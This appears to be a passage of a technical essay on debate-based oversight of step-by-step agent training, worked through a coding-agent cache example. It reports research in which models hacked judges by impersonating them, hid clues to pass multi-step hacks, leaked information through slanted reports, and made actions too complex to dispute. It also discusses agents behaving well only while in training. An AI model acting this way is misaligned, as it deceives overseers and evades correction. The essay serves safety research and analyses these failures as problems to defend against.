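When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a judge's votes with no critic, it found such weaknesses and began to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Kenton and colleagues suggest that such tricks may also generalize more easily than real skill, because a judge's errors may be much the same across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A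 phrase that gets the judge's vote on one pull request will probably work on the next, and each success reinforces it.

A critic can learn to attack the new kind of bad action as it becomes common only if it keeps training alongside the agent. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, fixed critics were no improvement on having none. Even a critic that keeps learning has to find the flaw and get the judge to recognise it. The developer can check progress by remeasuring acceptance rates on the agent's latest proposals, but this requires an independent way to tell which are bad. Planting known flaws is easier, but the flaws a developer thinks to plant may not resemble the ones the agent has found.

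### What to ask the judge

For the verdict to serve as approval, the judge has to estimate what the action does for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues show what an ideal estimate would be. Let s′ be the state after the action, and let V(s′) be the total reward to expect from there on if some particular policy (a rule for choosing actions) carries on with the task. Set

approval = expected value of V(s′)

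If V assumes the best possible policy, a perfectly optimised myopic agent will also be the best possible over the whole task. If V assumes that a human expert carries on, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. These results assume that the approval is exact and that the task's reward measures the right thing, and a debate can't guarantee either. They still give the judge a quantity to estimate. For the merge, it would be roughly how much better off the login service will be at the end if the company merges this change now and the agent carries on.

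"Is the project going well?" is a poor substitute, because after thirty steps of good work the answer is yes whatever the agent does next, so every action gets about the same score. The question also undervalues preparation. Reading the deployment settings before touching the cache doesn't make any page load faster, but it may be the most valuable thing the agent can do at that point. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model scored the steps of recorded household tasks. The model distinguished useful steps from useless ones much better when asked whether an action had helped than when asked whether the task would succeed.

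When the judge is asked "Should this action go ahead?" and the reward is the share of yes votes, the reward measures how consistently the judge approves an action rather than how valuable the action is. Correcting a typo earns 1 because the judge will approve it every time, while adding an index that halves the load on the database might earn 0.8 because it carries some risk. The agent may therefore learn to correct typos instead of making more useful changes. The developer can avoid this by asking the judge for a graded estimate of value, or by making each action compete with a baseline that already does something useful.

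The judge should also give credit for undoing a mistake. If the agent has merged the flawed cache and now proposes to revert it, the project is in a worse state than it was the day before, but reverting is now the right action. Giving this credit would require care in ordinary training on the sum of step rewards, because an agent could create problems to earn credit for fixing them. Under the myopic objective, the action that caused the problem gets no credit for the later fix.

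### Keeping outcomes out of the verdict

Approval must not depend on outcomes even if the agent being trained never carries out the later steps itself. Farquhar and colleagues used loan applications to demonstrate the problem. Their agent first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The data were constructed so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so the agent could gain by hiding clues to nationality in the rewritten text.

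The myopic agent did not do this when approval was based on how the rewritten text looked. The researchers then replaced that approval with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The agent learned to write the summary in a more or less favourable tone depending on nationality, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The two-step hack returned because approval now depended on the outcome, even though training was still myopic.

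A debate's verdict can also depend on how the task turns out. If the advocate may run the rest of the task on a copy of the login service and report the result, the verdict will depend partly on what later steps do with the agent's work. The developer can introduce the same dependence by training the judge to favour the kinds of step that preceded high final scores in the agent's earlier runs. A report on an outage that happened before the agent existed is safer evidence, because the agent can't have arranged it. Judging a step without seeing outcomes loses some accuracy. Liu and colleagues' judges did better when they saw the whole trajectory, and a judge who has to predict consequences will sometimes be wrong about them.

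Showing the overseer the immediate result of the action is a borderline case. In a 2025 discussion of MONA on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, recommended doing so when the agent operates a computer. He thought this seemed safe and would prevent a lot of silly errors, such as approving a click on the wrong link. The recommendation fits the causal analysis of Farquhar and colleagues, in which a myopic agent already has an incentive to influence the state its action directly produces.

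How much the immediate result includes depends on the size of the step. If the action is to open the pull request, the next state might include the results of automated tests, and the debaters can reasonably argue about those. If the action is to deploy the change and wait a week, the next state includes a week of logins, and the judge is again scoring outcomes. The agent can also influence what appears in the next state. Its code might print "all sessions cleared" whether or not it has cleared them, and the critic would have to notice that the message isn't evidence that it did.

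### Before the action or afterwards

If the debate happens before the action, the verdict can also stop the action, which matters when it would be hard to reverse. The developer can also score actions that nobody carries out. The coding agent could write ten versions of the pull request from the same starting point, and ten debates would show which the judge prefers without anyone merging any of them. Kenton and colleagues' training similarly picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps everything before it fixed, samples several versions of that turn and plays each debate to the end. It then updates only the sampled turn, so the comparison isolates that turn's effect.

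The disadvantage is that the agent has to wait for each debate. Shah has pointed out, in a different online discussion, that an overseer can hold the debates afterwards instead. In training, the agent could finish its task in an isolated copy of the login service, and all the debates about its actions could then run at the same time. The developer would have to cut off the record for each debate just after the action being judged (or after the next state, if the debaters may see it). Otherwise, a debater who knows that the merge caused an outage the next day will find some way to tell the judge, who will then be scoring the outcome instead of the action.

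Debating an action after the agent has taken it does not prevent the harm it causes. Once an agent is in use, Shah would expect debates to serve as a form of audit.

### Cost and the size of a step

The 2025 discussion began when a commenter asked what MONA would look like for a general-purpose agent that uses a computer. The commenter imagined a training run with a trillion basic actions. For each action, three models (one arguing for it, one arguing against it and a judge) would spend about 10,000 tokens debating how good it was, and the judge's evaluation would become the agent's reward. The commenter worried that the agent would learn to hack the judges by taking actions that looked good to them but accomplished nothing.

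Shah said that the set-up sounded reasonable, but that an agent as weak as the one described would not need debate. A human overseer would be enough, or perhaps a language model. The overseer would make mistakes. For instance, if the agent is supposed to book a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the "Menu" link. But the overseer can see the history, so it should then approve going back and clicking on "Book". Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

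This argument works well for mistakes that are visible and easy to undo. It works less well when a revoked user still has access, because nobody would see that from the next page of the login service. Later experiments by Kenton, Shah and colleagues also suggest that an agent doesn't have to be very capable to hack a judge. Their model started slightly worse than the judge at the mathematics and still learned to exploit the judge. The agent's capability relative to its judge seems to be what matters, so a developer who replaces the human judge with a cheap model lowers the capability an agent needs to hack it.

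Shah's other suggestion was to use larger actions. The commenter's figures allowed 10 trillion tokens for a trillion actions, or 10 tokens each, enough for little more than one click. Shah proposed letting the agent take perhaps 100 such actions in each step. If T is the number of tokens the agent produces, s the number in each step and D the number in each debate, the debates use

T × D / s

tokens in total. With D = 10,000 and s = 10, this is 1,000 tokens of debate for every token of action, or 10 quadrillion tokens for the whole run. With s = 1,000, the ratio falls to 10 and the total to 100 trillion.

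The same calculation works for one task. The software-engineering agents mentioned earlier averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If each debate takes 10,000 tokens, the token use is as follows.

| Size of a step | Debates per task | Tokens of debate | Compared with the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 64 | 640,000 | 4.9 times as long |
| Eight turns | 8 | 80,000 | 0.6 times as long |
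| The whole task | 1 | 10,000 | 0.08 times as long |

These figures don't include reading. If all three models read the trajectory so far before each of the 64 debates, they read about 12.6 million tokens in total. Storing and reusing earlier computations would reduce the computation needed. So would letting debaters reveal small parts of material that is too long for the judge to read, an idea from Irving and colleagues. The critic would quote the line that clears the cache, so the judge would not have to read the other 100,000 tokens.

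Larger steps save money but lose some of the method's benefits. An eight-turn step has more places to hide a flaw, and 10,000 tokens may not be enough to debate them all. The eight turns also share one reward, so the agent can be rewarded for a trick that spans several of them. If the step is the whole task, the optimisation is no longer myopic at all. But steps can vary in size and in how closely they are judged. A developer might use a quick score for opening a file and a full debate for a merge, with occasional debates on routine steps so that the agent doesn't learn to put its bad decisions there.

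Debate also slows down learning. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of what they used without a critic, and the proposer had to share each batch with the critic. Their debate runs therefore took more steps to reach peak accuracy. By contrast, scoring actions directly was cheap in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where a fixed model scored every action in a training run for $22 to $30.

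### Predicting the verdict

A learned predictor can save more time or compute, depending on what it takes as input. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts from the debate, which saves human time but still requires running the debate. They argue that the predictor can be less capable than the debaters, and can learn from less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The developer can test the predictor by comparing its verdicts with a human's on the same debates.

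Sukovic and Radanovic train a judge of this kind on recorded preferences between pairs of actions. It gives each action a score J based on the evidence, and training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring action a to action b is

exp J(a) / (exp J(a) + exp J(b))

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer the first action about 73% of the time.

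Another participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that human raters compare two next steps with the help of debaters, and mark down any step they could not follow, even if it was correct. A judge model would learn to imitate the raters, and the agent would then train on an approval model derived from the judge's scores. The participant thought it fairly safe to assume that this feedback would remain useful for agents below superhuman level and for reasoning of less than a million tokens.

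An approval model that reads only the action also saves the tokens a debate would use. But then no critic examines the proposal, and an agent that finds an error in the approval model can exploit it until somebody corrects the model. The developer can keep holding real debates on a random sample of actions and retrain the approval model on the verdicts. Debating 5% of the turns in a 64-turn task would take about 32,000 tokens instead of 640,000. At first, the sample would seldom include a trick that the agent uses in one action out of a thousand, but it would include the trick more often as the agent came to rely on it.

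## What theory says a debate over one action can settle

A debate about one pull request can be short even if the full case for and against it is enormous. If a debater has 20 points worth making at each turn, then over five turns there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible debates, and the judge hears only one. Whether the merge is a good idea depends on the whole tree of claims and replies, so it isn't obvious that one path through it should settle the question.

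One debate can settle whether the merge is good if both sides play well. If the merge is good, the advocate can answer each of the critic's 20 objections, each answer survives every possible rejoinder, and so on down to claims that the judge can check. A strong advocate therefore wins whichever path the critic picks. If the merge is bad, at least one objection has no successful reply, and a strong critic will choose it. In both cases, the side that wins the single debate is the side that would have won if all 3.2 million paths had been worked through. With weaker players, the result is only evidence. A critic that never thinks of the other three servers loses a debate it should have won, and the transcript doesn't reveal the mistake.

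The argument also depends on a strict rule. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, a debater that switches to a different argument admits defeat, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. If the critic raises revoked sessions, gets a good answer and moves on to memory use, it has lost, because revoked sessions were supposed to be its best objection. Human judges may find this rule unnatural. If a debater makes one impressive point and one misleading one, a judge may still believe the impressive point after the opponent has exposed the misleading one.

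### What a judge with limited time can decide

To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H that answers yes (1) or no (0). It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. If the advocate makes one statement x about a question q and nobody replies, the advocate can win whenever

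∃x H(q, x) = 1

that is, whenever some statement makes the judge say yes. Problems of this kind form the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. If the critic can reply with a statement y, the advocate needs an x that works against every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

With n statements in total, the condition becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

In words, the advocate can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of the critic's replies, so that the judge finally says yes whatever the critic says. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. For any such problem, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both sides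 play optimally in a debate of polynomial length.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose the advocate claims 169. It must also state how many of them are below 500 (the truth is 95), which commits it to a number for the upper half as well (the truth is 73). At least one of these counts must be wrong, so the critic picks a half with a wrong count, and they repeat the process on that half. After about ten halvings, the sides disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test without counting any primes.

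The theorem allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem, but a developer has to work with the judges available. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does show that, in principle, a judge's lack of time need not limit what a debate can decide.

### Halving the future

The same method works for an action whose merit depends on what happens over a long period. Suppose the merge deserves approval only if the login service works properly for the next 30 days. Assume for now that the service is deterministic, so its state at each minute follows from its state a minute earlier. The advocate describes the service after 43,200 minutes, and also after 21,600. If the final description is wrong, one half of the month must contain an error, and the critic says which. If the critic picks the second half, both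 sides accept the description of the midpoint, and the advocate describes the middle of that half. The process repeats, and after at most 16 halvings the sides disagree about a single minute.

An administrator revokes a user's access through one server, and in that minute the user asks another server for a page. According to the advocate's two descriptions, the service refuses the request. The critic replies that it lets the user in. The judge can settle this by reading the code, without waiting 30 days.

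This works only if the advocate can write down a complete description of the service at any moment and the judge can check one step. The simulated month must also include what users and administrators do and the coding agent's own later actions, none of which follow mechanically from the state a minute earlier.

### Futures that involve chance

Irving and colleagues point out that the halving method fails if the future is random, because a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that an administrator revokes a logged-in user's access. The advocate describes a month in which this never happens. Each day is plausible, so the critic has no false step to point to, but the probability of 30 such days in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A dishonest critic could mislead the judge in the same way by describing a month of extraordinarily bad luck.

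One remedy is to fix all the random numbers in advance and make them part of the question. This makes the future deterministic, so the theorem applies again, but models probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if small changes have large effects. The honest side could instead point to a total that looks wrong, such as zero revocations in a month when the company would expect three. That would work here, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a total exists in every case. The honest side could also describe a second month, just as plausible, that ends differently. This shows that one imagined month can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could make the same reply to a typical month. Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

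Sometimes the right conclusion to a debate is that nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided it can defend the admission against an opponent who claims to know. Without that condition, a debater could escape any hard question by calling it unanswerable. The acting agent still needs a step reward, so the developer has to decide beforehand what reward to give when a debate is unresolved.

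### An honest side with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem also assumes that the honest side can compute whatever it needs. In practice, the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps to win, which no real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proposes protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem directly.

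In the simplest of these, the advocate writes out its whole chain of reasoning, the critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For reasoning of T steps, the honest side needs computing time proportional to T log T, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T. For the merge, the advocate might set out 500 small claims. If the critic names claim 212, which states that a certain line clears the stored result on every server, the judge checks only that claim.

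In a more elaborate protocol, the advocate states the probability of each event but doesn't choose whether it happens. Each side then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. Suppose the advocate puts the chance of a revocation today at 0.1, and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6. They add up to 1.3, which becomes 0.3. This is above 0.1, so no revocation happens on the simulated day. The result is random as long as one side picks its number at random and neither sees the other's in advance. If the critic thinks a stated probability is wrong, it can stop the debate, and the judge tests that probability by sampling.

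With this protocol, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors along the way, but not with the length of the reasoning. If each probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. But even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million samples for one disputed step.

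K is large for some of the actions that matter most. Suppose the merge counts as a failure if a revoked user gets in during any of the month's 43,200 minutes. If the chance of a revoked user getting in rises from zero to 1 in 43,200 for each minute, the chance of at least one failure in the month rises from zero to 63%. K is then nearly as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves the judge no work. The guarantee is therefore weakest for actions whose danger is a rare event that could happen at any time.

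Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that a person with enough time could verify the whole argument by reading it, that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and that those judgments are right. They leave open what happens if people systematically misjudge some questions. Obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flawed step, also remain a problem.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. They show that a single model can instead prove its claims to a judge if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgments behind it changed. The judge can then rely on spot checks, about 1/ε of them in one protocol. Many pull requests are not robust in this sense. If one line out of 400 lets revoked users in, checking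 ten lines at random will find it only 2.5% of the time, whereas a critic that knows about the line can show it to the judge.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the debate and the input the judge must read. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE. So the judge needs to read very little to decide any problem that an efficient debate can decide.

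Their method treats the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate. The other gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then the value of the gate and of its two inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads

log₂ s + 3

bits, which is 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. It is impossible to do much better. When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and choosing at random what to read would save at most about three of them.

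For the login service, this suggests that a judge could decide about the merge after reading a line or two of code and a pointer to them. But the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that everybody knows the circuit. A human judge has no known circuit whose gates a debater could list, and a language model's circuit is far too complicated for the debaters to exploit. The paper lists weaker debaters, opaque judges and questions about human values as open problems. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of effort, since a judge can read the line that clears the cache in seconds and still need an hour to understand what it does. The debate itself may be extremely long, because one side has to write down every gate.

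### What else an honest debate can convey

A debate can reach the right verdict and still have unwanted effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many pieces of evidence would win the debate, and the debater picks those that also suggest somebody neglected the bridge's maintenance. The judge hasn't asked about maintenance but forms a view on it. Similarly, a coding agent could defend a good merge with evidence chosen to make a human colleague's earlier work look careless.

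Holland and colleagues study this in the doubly-efficient protocol for random events. Their advocate knows a hidden fact with two possible values. It estimates each probability honestly, then shifts the number it reports slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. If the shift is small enough, an honest critic has no grounds to object, and the advocate's chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of what the true answer would give it. The shifts add up, however. The information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

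Δ²T

where Δ is the size of the shift and T the number of steps, until the fact is largely out.

The proof requires the hidden fact to be uncertain beforehand and every step to have a probability between 1% and 99%. The effect is small in the short run. With K = 1, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, so the formula guarantees substantial disclosure only after millions of steps, far more than a debate about one pull request would have. But a debater arguing in ordinary language can choose its evidence, emphasis and order, which gives it far more freedom than making tiny changes to a probability would.

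As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the average drift over the last W reports as well as any single report. With a window of 100 reports, the smallest persistent shift the critic can detect is about a tenth as large as before. An advocate that shifts its reports by more than the new limit wins at most 1 debate in 150, while one that reports honestly still wins at least 60% of debates when it is right. The judge must do more work to check the whole window, and the remedy covers only this one way of passing on information.

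An agent might also use one debate to influence how the same judge sees its later proposals. Myopic optimisation removes the reward for doing this.

### Average behaviour and irreversible actions

These theorems describe what happens when debaters follow the right strategies. A trained agent will follow them only approximately, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to say how often it will go wrong and what the consequences would be. Buhl and three co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketch a safety case in which debates decide questions such as whether an action is the right next step for answering a research question. For the argument to hold, training must bring the agent close to the best possible play, and an agent that plays this well must be wrong in only a small fraction of cases. Continued training after deployment must keep the error rate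 below some limit ε, and errors at that rate must not be able to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last condition comes from Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, who calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes account of a mistake. If the reward were perfect, the aim would be to lose no more than about ρk√T over T decisions, compared with an agent that always acted as it should. Debate verdicts are not perfect, so Buhl and co-authors add a term for the fraction ε′ of cases in which even a well-trained agent errs. The average loss per decision is then roughly

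ρk/√T + ρε′

The first term shrinks as the agent makes more decisions, because retraining corrects the agent's mistakes. After a hundred times as many decisions, it is a tenth as large. The second term does not shrink, because it represents mistakes that the verdicts miss. Christiano notes that such bounds have been proved only for models simpler than neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

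An average error rate is useful if the company can absorb individual mistakes. Suppose the coding agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad. Buhl and co-authors cautiously assume that each error does as much damage as it could, and then ask how many bad actions a disaster would require. If it would take 50, the ten or so that the agent is likely to take aren't enough. But if one bad merge can expose every customer's records, the same error rate is far too high.

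Two parts of the safety case fail when an action is irreversible. The company can no longer tolerate occasional errors, and it can't rely on further training to correct the agent, because the correction would come after the harm. An agent that behaves well only while it believes it is in training would need just one opportunity to cause that harm. Even a very low step reward for a disastrous merge would only make the agent less likely to propose such a merge again.

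A debate held before the action could still block it. In the sketch, Buhl and co-authors propose holding n debates on each research paper the agent writes and accepting the paper only if it passes all of them. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad actions and its errors are independent, three debates reduce this to 0.1%. But extra debates, like extra votes, don't help with a flaw that the judge misses every time. Buhl and co-authors also suggest debating many candidate actions before taking any, and acknowledge that this would only partly solve the problem. They don't consider the whole argument strong with present techniques. In particular, nobody yet knows how to rule out that an agent avoids certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

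Prover–estimator debate, the protocol on which Buhl and co-authors base their sketch, leads at equilibrium to honesty on all but a small fraction of questions. The newer *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is the best policy on each individual question. This removes a gap in the incentives, but a trained agent may still fail to follow them on the one question that matters.

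It may be easier to change the action. The company could let the coding agent merge its cache on one server that handles only test accounts, keep the old code ready, and watch for revoked users who get in. A mistake would then do little harm, and the company could correct it before the change reached anyone else.

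## Obfuscated arguments about a single action

Many of the guarantees above assume that the honest side can find the flaw in a wrong argument, but often it can't. A reviewer may be confident that a pull request will cause trouble without being able to point to the line responsible. If the pull request's author can't point to it either, the debate has no obvious way to settle the question.

### Debates about physics

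Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found the problem in debates between people, who argued about physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Some of the first judges, hired online, paid too little attention, so the researchers began screening them. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them. The researchers also changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a new way to win. For example, when debaters evaded questions, the researchers made each round continue from one disputed claim.

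Those changes dealt with several tricks, but a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano give examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, in which they saw no easy way to find the mistake except to check every claim. Honest arguments did not look very different. In two of them, less than half of the argument already took about 30 claims. When the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, their largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably unreasonable.

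As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear from the debates how often the trick would work.

Their definition of an obfuscated argument has four parts:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
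- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to turn up one of those steps.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A sound argument can be just as long and fragile as an obfuscated one. The judge will confuse the two unless the debater with the sound argument can show that its opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one.

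Both debaters can know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard and that a failure to find factors therefore means little. They worry more about knowledge that comes from experience. The critic of the login service may have seen thousands of caching changes and recognise this one as the sort that fails, but the judge has no way to check this.

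### How to build one

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its own mistakes are. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the subclaim, claims that the answer follows from it, and then defends both claims in the same way.

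Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that shows why this works. Suppose the cache will let in some revoked users and the coding agent has to defend the false claim F, that it won't. The agent picks a fact A that neither side can easily check, say that the session library empties its memory at every restart. It then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

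If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in formal logic "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and identifying it requires knowing whether A is true. The agent can split each claim again, using a new uncertain fact each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

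### A case with 1,000 steps

Now suppose the agent's case for the merge has 1,000 steps and that each step, taken by itself, is 99.9% likely to be true. The case fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the case probably contains a mistake, and the critic can honestly say so. But if the judge asks which step is wrong, the critic has to guess. A flawed case has about 1.6 bad steps on average, so the critic will name a sound step about 99.8% of the time.

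The judge learns almost nothing from checking that step. Once the judge has found m steps to be true, the chance that the whole case holds is 0.999^(1000 − m).

| Steps checked, all true | Chance that the whole case holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 100 | 40.6% |
| 500 | 60.6% |
| 950 | 95.1% |

The judge sees much the same debate whether the case is sound or flawed. The advocate says the risk of a mistake is small enough to ignore, the critic says it isn't, and the step they look at is fine. A judge who had time to check 950 steps would have little need for a debate. As Barnes and Christiano point out, the debaters could then write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate human judgment go through them.

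They conclude that debate can establish only arguments that are small enough to search or so robust that it would take many mistakes to overturn them. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind to support them. The problems debate can settle with such arguments are a much smaller class than PSPACE, which debate can reach only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

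### Small actions with large arguments

A small action can require a large argument, because the size of an argument depends on how much it has to rule out. Suppose the coding agent next proposes to change a single number, so that the cache keeps each result for ten minutes instead of five. The judge can read the change in a second, but whether it is wise may depend on how each of the company's other services uses sessions, what happens when a server restarts halfway through a revocation, and what the company has promised customers about closing accounts.

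An argument can also be short for the agent and long for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned efficient rules of thumb from its training data. Each of its steps may stand for many smaller steps that a person could judge. If the agent reasons in 200 steps and each takes 200 smaller steps to justify, the full argument has 40,000. A debate that examines only one disputed step needs the agent's 200 steps and the 200 that justify the disputed one, or 400 in total. But the critic has to know which of the agent's steps to dispute. If neither model can tell, the critic has to go through all of them, and the debate no longer saves any steps.

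People have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more questions on which an expert can justifiably be 90% confident than questions on which the expert could write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

### Where the flaw can hide

In the 1,000-step case, the obfuscation is in the defence of the action. The merge itself may be good or bad, and the judge can ask the advocate for a different argument. For instance, if the agent has measured how quickly all four servers refuse a revoked user, it can present the measurements instead of a chain of reasoning about the code.

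The action itself can also be obfuscated. If the pull request changes 8,000 lines, the critic may be unable to find the fault even if the agent's defence is only two sentences long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, though the legislators who passed them did not realise how much. The post suggests that an opponent with equal legal skill should help draft such laws. That could work against Moses, who knew where his phrases were, because somebody with the same knowledge could look for them. It may not work against a coding agent that has written tangled code and doesn't know where the bugs are, because a copy of the agent won't know either. A different argument doesn't help here because the company would still be merging the same patch, so the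 judge has to ask for a simpler one.

The critic can also obfuscate its attack on a good action. Against a safe merge, it might describe a chain of events in which one server restarts, its clock falls behind, a message arrives twice and, hundreds of plausible steps later, a user whose access was revoked gets in. At least one of those steps is wrong, but the advocate has to find it. A critic that makes up an error is easier to answer. Kenton and colleagues wrote a prompt telling a deliberately misaligned critic to invent a plausible error in a correct solution. Such a critic knows its objection is false, and an advocate with the same knowledge has a fair chance of showing why.

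In software, a critic that has found a real bug can usually write a test that fails, so the judge can reasonably give little weight to a long argument without one. Other objections don't come with a test, such as the claim that the cache will make the service harder to maintain over the next two years.

### What an unresolved debate teaches the agent

When neither side can find the flaw, the agent will learn from whatever verdict the judge usually gives. Suppose that when the arguments are short enough to follow, the judge accepts 85% of good actions and 25% of bad ones, as in the earlier example of a judge assisted by a critic. The step rewards then depend on how the judge treats a debate that is too large to resolve, as follows.

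| Proposed action | Unresolved counts as accept | Unresolved earns half | Unresolved counts as reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with a short argument | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bad, with a short argument | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Good, too large to resolve | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad, too large to resolve | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If unresolved debates count as acceptances, the agent maximizes its reward by making its actions too complicated to dispute. Such an action receives more reward than a good, simple one, whatever the quality of the work. The critic's lucky guesses barely change this, since one guess in a 1,000-step case lowers the average reward for a flawed action by less than 0.002.

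If unresolved debates count as rejections, the agent gains nothing from making its arguments complex. This default is safer, but it makes the agent less useful. The agent will learn to propose changes that it can justify briefly and to avoid moving the login service to a new session system, even if the service needs that most. The rule also lets the critic win just by making a debate look unresolved.

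Giving unresolved debates half marks encourages the agent to obfuscate. A bad action with a visible flaw gets 0.25, so the agent can double its reward by making the action harder to understand. The same problem arises if the judge awards the estimated chance that the case is sound, such as the 0.37 above. The judge has to keep lowering that estimate as more bad actions turn up among the unresolved ones, and the incentive disappears only when an unresolved action gets no more than a bad action that the critic has exposed. Leaving unresolved debates out of training doesn't solve the problem either. In methods that compare each reward with the average, this has about the same effect as giving the action the average reward, so a bad action still benefits from being too complicated to judge.

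### Whether smaller actions help

Smaller actions leave less room to hide a flaw inside a patch, but they do less to simplify the argument about it. Suppose the agent divides its merge into ten pull requests, each of which depends on 100 of the original 1,000 steps. The argument for each pull request holds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, but the chance that all ten hold is still 37%. If exactly one step is wrong, the critic in the debate containing it has to guess among 100 steps instead of 1,000. This raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the same chance it would have with ten guesses in the original debate.

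The argument also rarely divides cleanly between pull requests. The first of the ten might only add an empty structure for the cache, which does nothing until the others are merged. Since approval depends on the rest of the task, a debate about the first pull request has to cover much of the case for the other nine. Some faults also come from interactions between changes, and ten changes form 45 pairs, any of which could interact badly. The debate about the last change can cover its interactions with the earlier ones, but by then the debaters are arguing about the whole system again.

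Smaller actions help most when the judge can see that each one is harmless without predicting distant consequences. The trial merge for test accounts suggested earlier is an example, because the argument doesn't have to rule out harm to customers.

### Testing the advocate with a planted problem

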